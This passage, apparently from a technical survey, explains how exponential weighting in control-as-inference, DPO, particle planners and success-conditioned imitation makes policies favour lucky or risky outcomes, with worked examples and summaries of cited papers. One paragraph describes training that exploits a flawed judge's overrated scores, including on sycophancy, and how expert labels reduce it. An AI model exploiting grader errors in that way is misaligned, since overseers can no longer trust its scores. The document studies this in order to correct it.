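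| | Ordinary average over replies | Whole conversations reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the bold suggestion | 0.66 | 4.40 |
| Probability of making it | 21% | 92% |
| Average reward with real users | 1.82 | 1.21 |
| Computed value of the policy | 1.54 | 3.79 |
| Reward minus KL cost with real users | 1.54 | 0.37 |

The bold suggestion works 99.5% of the time in the reweighted conversations, but it will still work only 20% of the time with real users. The policy attains a value of only 0.37, compared with the computed value of 3.79. The reference model, which has no KL cost, scores 0.80, so this training makes the model worse by the training objective itself.

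Developers who train models on conversations often mask the text from users and tools, so that the model learns only from the tokens it wrote. This keeps the model from imitating that text, but it doesn't remove the tilting, because the assistant's tokens in a bold suggestion that happened to work still have a weight of e⁶.

### Preference training with random replies

DPO has a related problem with random replies, though its effect on risk is different. For a single answer, the formula for the optimal policy can be solved for the reward:

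r = α log(π*(answer)/π_ref(answer)) + V(prompt)

When a person compares two answers to the same prompt, V(prompt) cancels. The policy's log-probabilities are then enough to predict the comparison, and training adjusts the policy until the predictions fit. For a conversation, Xiong and colleagues show that another term appears:

R = α Σ log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(prompt) + Σ (V(s') − E[V(s')])

The last sum measures the luck in the outside replies. After the bold suggestion, it is 5.34 if the repair works and −1.33 if it fails. Weighted by probability, these values average to zero, but the sum doesn't cancel when someone compares two particular conversations.

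If the replies are deterministic, the term is always zero. Xiong and colleagues could leave it out because they worked on mathematical problems in which the model writes code and receives the code's output. Their training raised one model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.1% to 51.2%. They warn that the same loss is biased when a person or another language model replies. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) also relies on deterministic transitions to extend DPO to decision processes.

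A loss that ignores luck can make the model too cautious. DPO usually assumes that people prefer a conversation with return R₁ to one with return R₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)). Suppose one message always leads to a return of 1, and another leads to 10 with probability 0.1 and to −1 otherwise, depending on the user's reply. People then prefer the risky conversation almost every time it returns 10 and 12% of the time when it returns −1, or 21% of the time overall. If the reference is indifferent and α = 1, the loss therefore trains the model to send the risky message 21% of the time. The correct figure is 29%, and reweighting whole conversations gives 99.9%.

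So the biased loss doesn't make the model seek rare, large rewards, because a comparison records which conversation was better but barely reflects how much better once the difference is large. Comparisons hide rare, large losses for the same reason. If the risky message gives a return of 1.5 in 99% of cases and −1000 in the rest, the model learns to send it 62% of the time, although its average return is −8.5.

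Xiong and colleagues propose estimating V with a separate network and correcting each comparison for the effect of chance. They leave this to future work and note that it would make the method more like ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Noisy graders

The score can also be random. A person or a language model may give the same answer two different scores, and the model being trained doesn't control which score it gets. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) discusses this case in an appendix on control as inference. If the reward is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², exponentiating it before averaging adds the usual variance bonus, giving an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2α), so actions with noisier rewards look better.

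Suppose two answers both deserve a score of 5, but the grader's scores have a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 3 for the second. At α = 1, their effective rewards are 5.5 and 9.5. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the reweighted model produces the second 98% of the time.

De Vries and colleagues address this by making the probability of optimality depend on the mean reward. A program can train a predictor of the average reward and exponentiate its output instead of the individual scores, or it can average several scores for each answer before exponentiating. With n independent scores per answer, the advantage of the noisier answer falls from 4 to 4/n, so the model writes that answer 73% of the time with four scores and 56% with sixteen.

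The bias depends on whether scores are exponentiated before they are averaged. Averaging exp(score/α) over many gradings doesn't reduce the bias, because this average converges to the inflated value. A policy gradient that uses the scores directly avoids the bias because it averages them without exponentiating, so noise slows training but doesn't favour the noisier answer.

Uncertainty about the reward itself needs the same treatment. De Vries and colleagues point out that naive conditioning on success makes an agent's beliefs about its environment optimistic, as well as its transitions and rewards. A developer who trains several reward models because it is unclear which one is right faces this problem. Suppose four equally credible models all give one answer a 2, while another answer gets a 5 from one model and 0 from the rest, for a lower mean of 1.25. If the developer averages the scores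 before exponentiating, the trained model writes the second answer 32% of the time at α = 1. Exponentiating first raises this to 84%, as if the one favourable reward model were 98% certain to be right, even though training can't affect whether it is right.

Averaging doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake every time. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a judge that agrees with experts on typical answers but overrates a few rare ones. Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of bad answer 0.1% of the time, and the judge scores it 10 points above an ordinary answer. After training at α = 1, the model writes such answers 96% of the time because the judge's score is wrong. This can look like risk-seeking, since a rare, high score dominates the result, but the model controls which answers it writes and so obtains that score reliably.

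Repeated grading distinguishes the two problems, because fresh scores will usually be lower if the high score came from a noisy grader but will stay high if the judge systematically overrates the answer. Only an independent expert will disagree with the judge in the second case. Systematic errors are easy to miss before training, since 100 answers from the reference model have only about a 10% chance of including a bad one. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore collect expert labels on answers that would be likely under some plausible correction of the judge. In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with these labels reduced exploitation of its errors, but using labels on the reference model's typical answers did not.

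## Planning by sampling and learning from successful trajectories

Some programs have no explicit backup and instead simulate or record many trajectories, favour the ones that went well, and choose actions that are common among them. Whether such a program is risk-seeking depends on how a trajectory's weight grows with its return. If the weight is proportional to the return, the program ranks actions by their average return, but if the weight is an exponential of the return, it overvalues gambles just as the exponential backup does.

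### A particle planner

Sequential Monte Carlo is a sampling method that began as a way to estimate the hidden state of a changing system. Piche, Thomas and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Planning with Sequential Monte Carlo methods* (2019), turned it into a planner based on control as inference. A simple version has five steps:

1. Place N copies of the current state, the particles, in a simulator.
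2. For each particle, draw an action from the action prior and a next state from the transition probabilities.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by exp(r/α).
4. Draw N new particles from the old ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Then make all weights equal again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to the planning horizon. The share of surviving particles that began with a given action is the probability of taking that action now.

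With enough particles, these shares approach the conditioned policy. Step 2 uses the true transition probabilities, so lucky transitions occur at their true rate. Step 3 then gives more weight to the particles that had lucky transitions, and step 4 copies those particles.

For example, suppose 1,000 particles are split evenly between the two actions in the earlier choice, a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. At α = 1, about 50 of the 500 risky particles win, and each has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Each safe particle has a weight of about 2.7, and each losing one about 0.4. The winning particles have 99.9% of the total weight, so after resampling only about one particle in a thousand has the safe action.

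A least-squares fit to single sampled next states does not have this problem, but a particle planner has it even with one sampled next state per particle, because resampling compares the exponentials themselves.

Piche and colleagues also include the value of the next state in the weight, which helps when rewards come late. A lucky transition then gains weight as soon as it occurs. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* (2026) develops a planner that works from a programmed model and cost, without a learned value function.

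More computation makes the risk-seeking worse. With ten particles, five on each action, there is a 59% chance that none of the risky particles wins, and in that case the planner gambles with probability 12%. If at least one wins, it almost always gambles. Overall, it gambles 48% of the time, compared with 99.9% when there are many particles.

This risk-seeking does not arise if the simulator is deterministic. For example, *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applies particle methods to text, where a particle can gain weight only through the tokens the model itself samples.

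### How the number of particles sets the risk attitude

Maddison and colleagues made the number of particles, K, part of the objective. For a fixed policy, K particles go through the steps above, and Z is the average of their weights at each step, before resampling. The particle value function is the average of α Σ log Z over many runs, where the sum is over steps.

With one particle, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so the value is the average return. As K grows, the value approaches the certainty equivalent α log E[exp(R/α)]. For positive α and any K, the product of the Z's averages exactly E[exp(R/α)], so by Jensen's inequality the particle value can't exceed the certainty equivalent. For the gamble at α = 1, the values are as follows.

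| Particles | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 4.88 |
| 100 | 7.65 |
| no limit | 7.70 |

The sure payment is worth 1 with any number of particles, so the preference changes between two and three particles. A programmer who adds particles to use a faster computer may therefore change the risk attitude without changing the temperature. In this example the value rises with every added particle, but Maddison and colleagues left open whether it always does.

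One test of the objective used Cliffworld, a grid of 4 by 12 squares in which the shortest path to the goal runs beside a cliff. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for stepping off the cliff and −1 for every other move. Some policies trained with a positive risk parameter and a few particles learned to reach the goal. Ordinary policy gradients on the average return never did, even with 64 independent trajectories per update. However, every transition in Cliffworld is deterministic, so the agent can repeat any successful run exactly. The result is evidence that risk-seeking can help an agent explore its own actions, but it doesn't show how the agent would cope with environment noise.

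Particle methods are also useful when a risk-sensitive policy is the goal. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control as Rao-Blackwellized Markovian Score Climbing* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2023) uses a particle filter to optimize such a policy without learning a value function.

### Imitating successful trajectories

Success is often a yes-or-no event, such as a correct answer or a completed robot task. A developer can then collect trajectories, discard the failures and train a policy to imitate the rest. By Bayes' rule, this success conditioning gives

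p(a | s, success) = π₀(a|s) Q(s,a)/V(s)

where π₀ is the behaviour policy that produced the data, Q(s,a) is the probability of success after action a, and V(s) is the average of Q over π₀'s actions. Q averages over environment noise in the ordinary way and contains no exponential.

Suppose the behaviour policy picks two actions equally often, and they succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. In 1,000 attempts, the first action succeeds about 100 times and the second about 50 times, so the imitating policy takes them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The successful histories are all lucky, since neither action ever fails in them, but the better action still appears more often. The imitating policy succeeds 16.7% of the time, compared with 15% for the behaviour policy and 20% for always taking the first action.

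Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the chance of success. In each state, the relative gain from taking one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one is

Var(Q)/V²

where the variance is over the old policy's actions. The full gain from following the new policy throughout is at least as large. In the example, the standard deviation of Q is 0.05 and V is 0.15, which gives 1/9, the increase from 15% to 16.7%.

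The same number is the χ² divergence of the new policy from the old one, which is the average under π₀ of (π/π₀ − 1)². Success conditioning therefore changes the policy only as much as the choice of action influences success, and it barely helps when that influence is small. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and conditioning raises the overall success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1% of the possible gain.

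The guarantee holds only if success is possible from every state under the behaviour policy and the definition of success matches the goal by which the developer will judge the resulting policy. If several policies produced the data, the state must also include the history, because a single probability per state can't describe a mixture of policies.

The trained policy must also match the conditional probabilities, which is harder when the successful histories are lucky. For example, suppose an action leads to an easy state 10% of the time, where success is certain, and otherwise to a hard state where only 1% of attempts succeed. The hard state appears in 8% of successful trajectories that contain this action, but an agent that takes the action will face it 90% of the time. A neural network may then learn poorly in the state where it needs to act most often. Russo's error bound includes a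 factor for this mismatch, which disappears when transitions are deterministic.

Repeating the procedure, with each new policy producing the next set of trajectories, removes most of the excessive caution. Russo left open whether this converges. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that it reaches the highest possible value among policies that use only actions the first policy takes. The proof mainly assumes that every state has a positive value at the start. Brun and Sun credit Štrupl and colleagues with an earlier convergence proof for an equivalent method, and add explicit bounds on the number of rounds. For a single decision, n rounds multiply an action's original probability by its success probability to the power n. After five rounds, the odds favor the action with a 0.2 chance of success over the one with a 0.1 chance by 32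 to 1. In Russo's example of nearly equal actions, it takes 230 rounds for the probability of choosing the better one to reach 99%.

Brun and Sun's result also covers rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, with Q as the average discounted return. The update still multiplies the policy by Q and converges to the highest average return, although in this case it is no longer a conditional probability. By contrast, the repeated conditioning that Rawlik and colleagues studied in 2012 maximizes exponential utility.

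### Imitating high returns

When returns are numbers, a developer must decide which trajectories count as successful. In the choice between a gamble that returns 10 or −1 and a sure return of 1, this decision determines whether the trained policy gambles, assuming both actions are equally common in the data.

| Which trajectories count as successes | Success after safe action | Success after gamble | Trained policy gambles |
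|---|---|---|---|
| return above 0 | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| return above 5 | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| chosen at random, with probability (return + 1)/11 | 18% | 10% | 35% |

The last row illustrates a labelling rule that Russo calls faithful. The rule rescales returns to between 0 and 1 and uses each rescaled return as the probability that the trajectory counts as a success, which makes the ranking of actions risk-neutral.

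A threshold can improve the policy faster, as in the first row, but one that is too high favors actions whose rewards vary widely. Russo illustrates this with a choice among 100 actions. One has an average reward of 0.9, and its rewards are rarely far from that average. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards are often close to 0 or 1. Learning with moderately high thresholds finds the reliable action sooner than learning with faithful labels. Above a certain threshold, most of the trajectories that pass come from the volatile actions, and conditioning lowers the average reward.

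Return-conditioned methods label each trajectory with its return and train a policy on all of them. At test time, the user asks for a high return and the policy predicts the actions that accompanied such returns in the training data. Decision Transformer (2021) does this with the kind of neural network used in language models. Rawat reports a 2022 proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that such methods find optimal policies only under strong assumptions, including nearly deterministic transitions and data that cover expert behaviour.

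Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated the failure with a choice among three actions. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the data contain all actions equally often, one third of the trajectories with a return of 1 come from this gamble and two thirds from the safe action. A policy that imitates these trajectories earns −0.17 on average, and more data won't change this.

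They also tested the methods on two games. In Connect Four, the agent plays an opponent that has a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column, and it earns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, it earns 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The table gives each method's best average return over three training runs, where the maximum is 1. Conservative Q-learning estimates values from recorded data, and ESPER is Paster and colleagues' method.

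| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four score for Decision Transformer is uncertain, because the paper's text gives its average return as no more than 0.2, equivalent to winning 60% of games. In 2048, the only possible returns are 0 and 1, so asking for a return of 1 is success conditioning. Russo's result suggests that the low 2048 score reflects excessive caution rather than a preference for spread, since a lucky win by a random player is still an example to imitate. The gambling task is therefore the clearest evidence of risk-seeking in these experiments.

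ESPER first sorts trajectories into clusters. It trains a second network to predict the next state from the cluster and the past, and adjusts the clusters so that knowing the cluster doesn't help this prediction. It then labels each trajectory with the average return of its cluster instead of its own return. In the gambling task, ideal clusters would correspond to the three actions, so a winning gamble would get the gamble's average return as its label. The method depends on a good model of the transitions, and Paster and colleagues warn that its training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

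They also prove that an agent can reliably reach a requested outcome if and only if conditioning on that outcome leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Success conditioning usually does change these probabilities, but this is compatible with Russo's guarantee, which concerns whether the agent improves, not whether it reliably gets what it requests. In the example with chances of 0.2 and 0.1, an agent that asks for success gets it only 16.7% of the time, which is unreliable but still better than before.

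### Averaging before weighting

For a particle planner, the most direct repair is to average over next states before taking the exponential. A program can draw n next states for each action, average their values and exponentiate the average. Some bias remains because the average of n draws is itself random. For independent draws X₁, ..., Xₙ,

α log E[exp((X₁ + ... + Xₙ)/(nα))] = nα log E[exp(X/(nα))]

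The right-hand side is the certainty equivalent at temperature nα. The planner chooses between actions at temperature α but values environment noise at the higher temperature nα. At α = 1 with one draw, it takes the gamble on 10 or −1 in 99.9% of cases. This falls to 46% with ten draws and 30% with a hundred, compared with 29% under the expectation backup.

*Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) removes luck from the weight. The method generates particles with a policy π and multiplies each particle's weight by π'(a|s)/π(a|s), where π' is an improved policy, for example π reweighted by the exponential of the ordinary Q-value. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and a lucky next state doesn't increase a particle's weight. Oren and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is better than π if the planner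 has the true model and exact values. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also uses this ratio.

An implementation can reintroduce the problem if it approximates Q(s,a) by r + γV(s'), as Oren and colleagues allow, where γ is the discount factor. This is exact when transitions are deterministic, but if s' is a single random draw, the exponential again favours particles with lucky draws.

Even with correct weights, repeated resampling may leave only particles that share the same first action, and searching further ahead then can't change the decision. Oren and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping a value estimate for every first action. Their planner also repeatedly discards the weaker half of the actions and doubles the particles for the rest. In their experiments, it improved with deeper search, while the ordinary particle planner got worse.

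This collapse can look like risk-seeking because the planner seems certain about a doubtful action. Repeating the equal-mean test many times distinguishes the two, since collapse alone should favour each action about equally often, while exponential weighting favours the gamble.

### Weighting whole policies

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) infers a policy instead of a trajectory. Each deterministic policy π, which fixes one action for each state, gets a weight of exp(J(π)/α), where J(π) is its average return and Tolpin sets α to 1. The average over environment noise is taken before the exponential, so policies with equal average returns have equal weights, however much their returns vary. The agent draws a policy from the resulting distribution and follows it.

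For a single decision, this gives the same probabilities as the expectation backup with softmax choice. The two can differ when the agent returns to a state. In one of Tolpin's examples, the first action gives no reward and leads back to the same state half the time, while the second gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Policy inference takes the second action 73% of the time. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning takes it 55% of the time, because the agent makes a new random choice on each visit and receives an entropy bonus each time.

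A simulator gives individual returns, not J(π), so exponentiating one simulated return per particle would bring back exponential utility. Tolpin therefore makes all particles in a run share the same environment noise, so two particles that take the same action on the same visit to a state move to the same next state. In the gamble on 10 or −1, the risky particles then either all win or all lose. If equal numbers of particles take each action, the risky ones hold nearly all the weight in the one run in ten where they win and 12% in the others, for an average of 21%. This is far below the 99.9% that exponential utility gives, but it is also below the 29% that exp(J(π)) requires.

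Tolpin trains a network to propose actions by maximizing the average logarithm of the total weight. For a single decision, one particle gives exactly 29%. With more particles, particle value functions drift towards the exponential criterion, but shared noise prevents this drift in Tolpin's method.

A small experiment shows the effect of sharing noise. An agent on a grid starts next to a swamp worth −5 and a short distance from a goal worth 5, and each move goes in the intended direction only half the time. The policy learned with shared noise mostly steps away from the swamp first, while the one learned with independent noise often takes the shortest path to the goal and risks slipping into the swamp.

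The larger experiments don't show that policy inference earns more than soft actor-critic, and Tolpin doesn't claim that it does. In Triangle Tireworld, where an agent with a flat tyre and no spare is stuck, policy inference reached the goal in 47% of episodes on the easiest reported problem, compared with 58% for soft actor-critic. Dividing the rewards by five, which has the same effect as raising the temperature, increased policy inference's success rate to 57%. Tolpin's explanation is that large rewards make the distribution over policies too concentrated and the training results too variable. This seems more likely than remaining risk-seeking, which a higher temperature would also reduce, because soft actor-critic averages over next states in the ordinary way and also did worse at a lower temperature, falling to 50%.

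### A Poisson number of outcomes

No estimator that uses a fixed number of simulated returns is unbiased for exp(E[U]) under every distribution of U. The average of any function of n independent draws is a polynomial in the outcome probabilities, and exp(E[U]) is not. An unbiased estimator does exist if the number of draws is random.

Let U be a non-negative payoff. For each candidate action, draw n from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, simulate n independent outcomes, and use the product U₁U₂...Uₙ as the action's weight. If n is zero, the weight is 1. For a given n, independence makes the average product E[U]ⁿ. The Poisson probability of n is e⁻¹/n!, so the overall average is

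Σ (e⁻¹/n!) E[U]ⁿ = e⁻¹ · exp(E[U])

where the sum runs over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor e⁻¹ is the same for every action and cancels when the program compares them. A sampler that uses these weights therefore chooses actions in proportion to the prior times exp(E[U]), without any preference for spread.

This applies to returns at temperature α if U = (R + c)/α, with the constant c large enough to make every U non-negative. In the gambling example, c = 1 and α = 1 turn the payoffs 10 and −1 into 11 and 0, and the sure payment into 2. The average weights are e⁰·¹ for the gamble and e for the safe action, so the agent gambles 29% of the time, as it should.

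Although the average is right, individual weights can be extremely noisy. A single losing draw makes the gamble's weight zero, while successive wins give weights of 11, 121, 1,331 and so on. The variance of the weight is about 54,000 times the square of its mean, so a program needs to average about 54,000 weights to reduce the standard error to the size of the mean.

Taking more draws per weight helps. If n has mean λ and the program divides each factor by λ, the average weight becomes exp(E[U] − λ), and its variance relative to the squared mean is

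exp(E[(U − λ)²]/λ) − 1

This is small when λ is large and c keeps U close to λ. With λ = 100 and c = 99.9, the relative variance for the gamble falls to 0.12. The number of draws needed grows roughly as Var(R)/α², so halving the temperature requires about four times as many draws.

With this much computation, the Poisson method is only modestly better than simple averaging. Averaging 100 draws and then exponentiating is about equally noisy and leads to gambling 30% of the time instead of 29%. The Poisson method is more useful when a program must sample from the exact distribution, because the only remaining error then comes from having too few samples.

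It also requires a known lower bound on returns and a simulator that can restart from the same state, so a program can't apply it to a single recorded outcome. In problems with several steps, the program must fix a complete policy before drawing the n trajectories. If it chose later actions separately for each trajectory after seeing the noise, U would measure the return an agent could get by knowing the noise in advance.

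## Choosing a risk attitude deliberately

Some researchers deliberately keep the preference for risk, usually because it makes an agent explore, and others want to turn it into caution. Either choice requires knowing what each policy optimizes, because control as inference can lead to three different policies with the same rewards, temperature and action prior.

### What three policies optimize

Let π be a policy, p the true transition probabilities and q a set of imagined ones. The conditioned policy, together with the tilted dynamics, solves

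max over π, q of E[R − α Σ KL(π||prior) − α Σ KL(q||p)]

The policy that makes success most probable solves

max over π of α log E[exp(R/α)] = max over π, q of E[R − α Σ KL(q||p)]

It pays nothing for departing from the action prior, so it has no reason to act at random. The causal-entropy policy, written with a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus, solves

max over π of E[R − α Σ KL(π||prior)]

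where the average uses the true transitions.

The table below compares the three policies at α = 1 for the machine that breaks half the time when its operator pushes it. The last row is the plan with the highest average return.

| Policy | Pushes first | Average return | Probability that both steps are optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| conditioned | 79% | 9.07 | 38% |
| most probable success | 100% | 9.00 | 50% |
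| causal-entropy | 33% | 9.47 | 23% |
| steady work, then push | 0% | 10.00 | 14% |

The conditioned policy isn't optimal by either measure, because its objective also includes the imagined transitions. It can still be described exactly using only the real ones. Among all policies run under the true dynamics, it minimizes the KL divergence from the posterior over successful trajectories to the policy's own trajectories. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi et al., 2025) relates this description to earlier work on matching distributions. The causal-entropy policy minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction.

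The direction matters because a KL divergence averages over its first argument. For the conditioned policy, the average is over successful trajectories, in which the pushed machine almost always survives, whereas for the causal-entropy policy it is over the trajectories the agent will experience, including those in which the machine breaks down.

### From risk-seeking to risk-averse with one parameter

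In *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence*, Ito and Kashima connect these policies by replacing the KL divergence with a more general measure. The Rényi divergence of order k is

D_k(p||q) = (1/(k − 1)) log Σ p(x)^k q(x)^(1−k)

and it approaches the KL divergence as k approaches 1. They set the order to 1 + η and minimize the divergence of a policy's trajectories, under the true dynamics, from the successful ones.

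To see what this optimizes, subtract the action penalty along a trajectory from its return:

G = R − α Σ log(π(a|s)/p(a|s))

The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two trajectory distributions, which leaves p(success)·exp(−G/α). Substituting this into the definition gives

D = (1/η) log E[exp(−ηG/α)] + log p(success)

Because the last term doesn't depend on the policy, minimizing D means maximizing the certainty equivalent of G at temperature −α/η. A positive η makes the agent risk-averse and a negative η makes it risk-seeking. As η approaches zero, the temperature's magnitude grows without limit and the objective becomes the causal-entropy one.

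The optimal policy is still a softmax over Q at temperature α, and only the average over next states changes. The figures below are for α = 1 and a choice between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise.

| η | Value of the gamble | Gambles |
|---|---|---|
| near −1 | 7.70 | 99.9% |
| −0.5 | 5.47 | 98.9% |
| −0.1 | 0.83 | 46% |
| near 0 | 0.10 | 29% |
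| 0.5 | −0.79 | 14% |
| 1 | −0.89 | 13% |

Ito and Kashima obtain the conditioned policy only as the limit of the optimal policies as η approaches −1 from above. At exactly −1, the objective α log E[exp(G/α)] equals α log p(success) for every policy that gives all actions some probability, because the factor prior/π in exp(G/α) cancels the policy's own probabilities. Their policy gradient has a factor of 1 + η, so it is also zero there.

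When transitions are deterministic, the optimal policy is the same for every η above −1. The agent still acts at random and its return still varies, but the softmax policy satisfies Q(s,a) − α log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) = V(s) for every action, so an action with a lower Q(s,a) has a correspondingly smaller penalty. G is therefore the same for every trajectory from a given start, so it carries no risk.

Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, prove a continuous-time version. As in linearly solvable control, noise and control must act through the same channels. In one dimension, with a control cost of Ru²/2 and noise variance σ², the earlier condition α = Rσ² becomes α = (1 + η)Rσ². The coefficient of risk aversion is η/α, so it stays below 1/(Rσ²) however large η is. A designer who needs risk aversion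 above this limit has to change the control cost.

### The pendulum experiment

Ito and Kashima also modified soft actor-critic to use the new objective and tested it on Pendulum-v1, a standard simulated task in which a motor must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. They trained policies on a pendulum of length 1.0, chose one policy for each value of η, and ran each one without retraining at lengths of 1.25 and 1.5.

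The policies' performance did not differ significantly during training. On the longer pendulums, the average cost rose less for policies with a larger η, and the risk-seeking policies performed worst. At length 1.5, ordinary soft actor-critic produced a second cluster of episodes with high costs, while the cost distribution for η = 0.02 changed little.

The result agrees with the known robustness of risk-averse control, but it is weak evidence that the objective caused the difference. Pendulum-v1 starts from a random position and then moves deterministically, so Ito and Kashima's theorem implies that the exact optimal policy is the same for every η they tried. The differences must come from the limits of the neural networks and their training, or from which policy Ito and Kashima chose for each η. A test with random disturbances during training and several policies for each η would be more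 informative.

Learning failed when η was above 0.03 or below −0.03. Values this small would hardly matter in the gambling example, but here η multiplies the cost of a whole episode. By the variance approximation, setting η to 0.02 adds about 100 to the cost that the agent minimizes if episode costs have a standard deviation of 100. The gradients contain exponentials of η times the cost, so they can become extremely large or small. Ito and Kashima note that the usable range depends on the scale of the costs and that other methods based on exponential utility have the same difficulty.

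### Separate prices for actions and transitions

Bhole and colleagues choose the risk attitude more directly, by giving the two KL penalties different weights. α weights the penalty for departing from the reference policy, and κ weights the penalty for departing from the true transitions. This gives the same two-temperature backup as planning entropy, with κ in place of 1/λ. The average over next states uses κ, and the softmax over actions, weighted by the reference policy, uses α. Here κ can also be negative, in which case the agent plans as if an opponent chose the transitions. The Rényi family gives the same backup with κ = −α/η. Bhole and colleagues also allow κ between 0 and α, which makes the agent even more risk-seeking than the conditioned policy. At α = 1 and κ = 0.5, the gamble on 10 or −1 is worth 8.85, compared with 7.70 under the conditioned policy.

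The case κ = α is special because it makes the Bellman equation linear. Writing z(s) = exp(V(s)/α) turns the backup into

z(s) = Σ p(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/α) · (E[z(s')^(α/κ)])^(κ/α)

If κ = α, both powers equal 1 and z(s) is a weighted sum of the values z(s'). For any other κ, the equation averages a power of z(s') instead. With κ = −α, for example, it takes the harmonic mean of the values z(s').

Because the equation is linear, a program can estimate z by running the reference policy many times and averaging exp(R/α), without working backwards from the last step. It can also combine solutions to separate tasks. Suppose a robot may finish at either of two depots, and exp(r/α) for the final reward is the sum of one term for each depot. Then z for the whole task is the sum of the z's for the two separate tasks. If these are 0.3 and 0.1 in the robot's current state, the best policy there mixes the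 two separate policies with weights of 75% and 25%.

In a noisy environment, however, κ = α also brings back the conditioned policy's risk-seeking.

### Why repetition removes only one penalty

Rawlik and colleagues showed that repeated conditioning converges to the policy with the highest exponential utility. Bhole and colleagues explain this with a general method of optimization that replaces a difficult objective by an easier bound at each round. Let

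J(π,q) = E[R − κ Σ KL(q||p)]

be the objective without an action penalty, and let π_k be the current policy. Using π_k as the reference gives the regularized objective

J(π,q) − α Σ KL(π||π_k)

The regularized objective never exceeds J, and the two are equal at π = π_k. The policy that maximizes the regularized objective therefore has a J at least as high as that of π_k, and it becomes the next reference policy. When the policy stops changing, the action penalty is zero.

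By contrast, repetition never removes the transition penalty, because its reference is always the true dynamics. κ therefore continues to set the risk attitude, while α affects only the size of each step. If κ = α, every round is an ordinary conditioning step. If the program fixes the transitions instead, the same argument shows that repetition leads to the highest average return.

Starting from equal probabilities, repeated conditioning at α = 1 changes the machine operator's policy as follows.

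| Rounds | Pushes first | Probability that both steps are optimal | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% | 8.75 |
| 1 | 79% | 38% | 9.07 |
| 2 | 93% | 47% | 9.05 |
| no limit | 100% | 50% | 9.00 |

The probability of success rises in every round. The average return improves at first, because the operator learns to push at the last step, and then falls as the operator also pushes more often at the start.

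### Risk-seeking as a numerical aid

*Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues, 2021) uses risk-seeking to help a planner find a good controller. The method treats the controls as unknown inputs and the cost as a measurement, as if a sensor had reported that the system reached its target. It then runs an algorithm for estimating hidden states forwards and backwards along the trajectory, and uses the resulting controller as the prior for the next round.

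Each round also sets the temperature in proportion to the average cost of the current trajectory, so as the controller improves, the temperature falls and the planner becomes more risk-seeking. Watson and colleagues don't fix the temperature in advance because at a high temperature the cost has little influence, and the planner hardly improves the controls. At a low one, the forward pass may ignore the dynamics and plan a trajectory that the system can't follow.

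Risk-seeking also avoids a numerical problem that affects risk-averse control. Suppose the future cost of being at position x is vx²/2, and noise with variance σ² disturbs the next position. Averaging exponentially at temperature α changes the coefficient v to

v' = 1/(1/v + σ²/α)

For a positive α, v' is always finite and smaller than v, but the denominator can reach zero when α is negative. With v = 2 and σ² = 1, v' is 1.33 at α = 4 and 4 at α = −4. At α = −2 the denominator is zero because the average exponential cost is infinite.

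The same formula shows that this stability comes with weaker control. Suppose a controller can push the point back towards zero at a cost of u²/2. A risk-neutral controller corrects 67% of any deviation, while the risk-seeking one at α = 4 corrects 57% and the risk-averse one at α = −4 corrects 80%. The risk-seeking controller corrects less because it is computed as if the noise will help move the point back towards zero. Watson and colleagues compare this to the "turn-off phenomenon", in which a controller acts less when its model of the system is uncertain. They consider it useful when a learned model is unreliable, since strong corrections might exploit the model's errors.

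The case for exploration rests partly on a one-step example with an uncertain model. It compares the inference method with the upper confidence bound, a rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated value of each option. As the bonus increased, that rule's choices moved towards the most uncertain controls. The inference method kept choosing an effective control over a range of temperatures, because it favoured uncertainty only where a low cost was plausible. This single example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often the method explores better.

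Watson and colleagues also report that their solver outperformed popular alternatives on simulated nonlinear tasks. The comparison tested the whole solver, including its more accurate approximations, so it doesn't show how much risk-seeking contributed. They warn that at a low temperature the method can exploit random disturbances if the environment is noisy enough.

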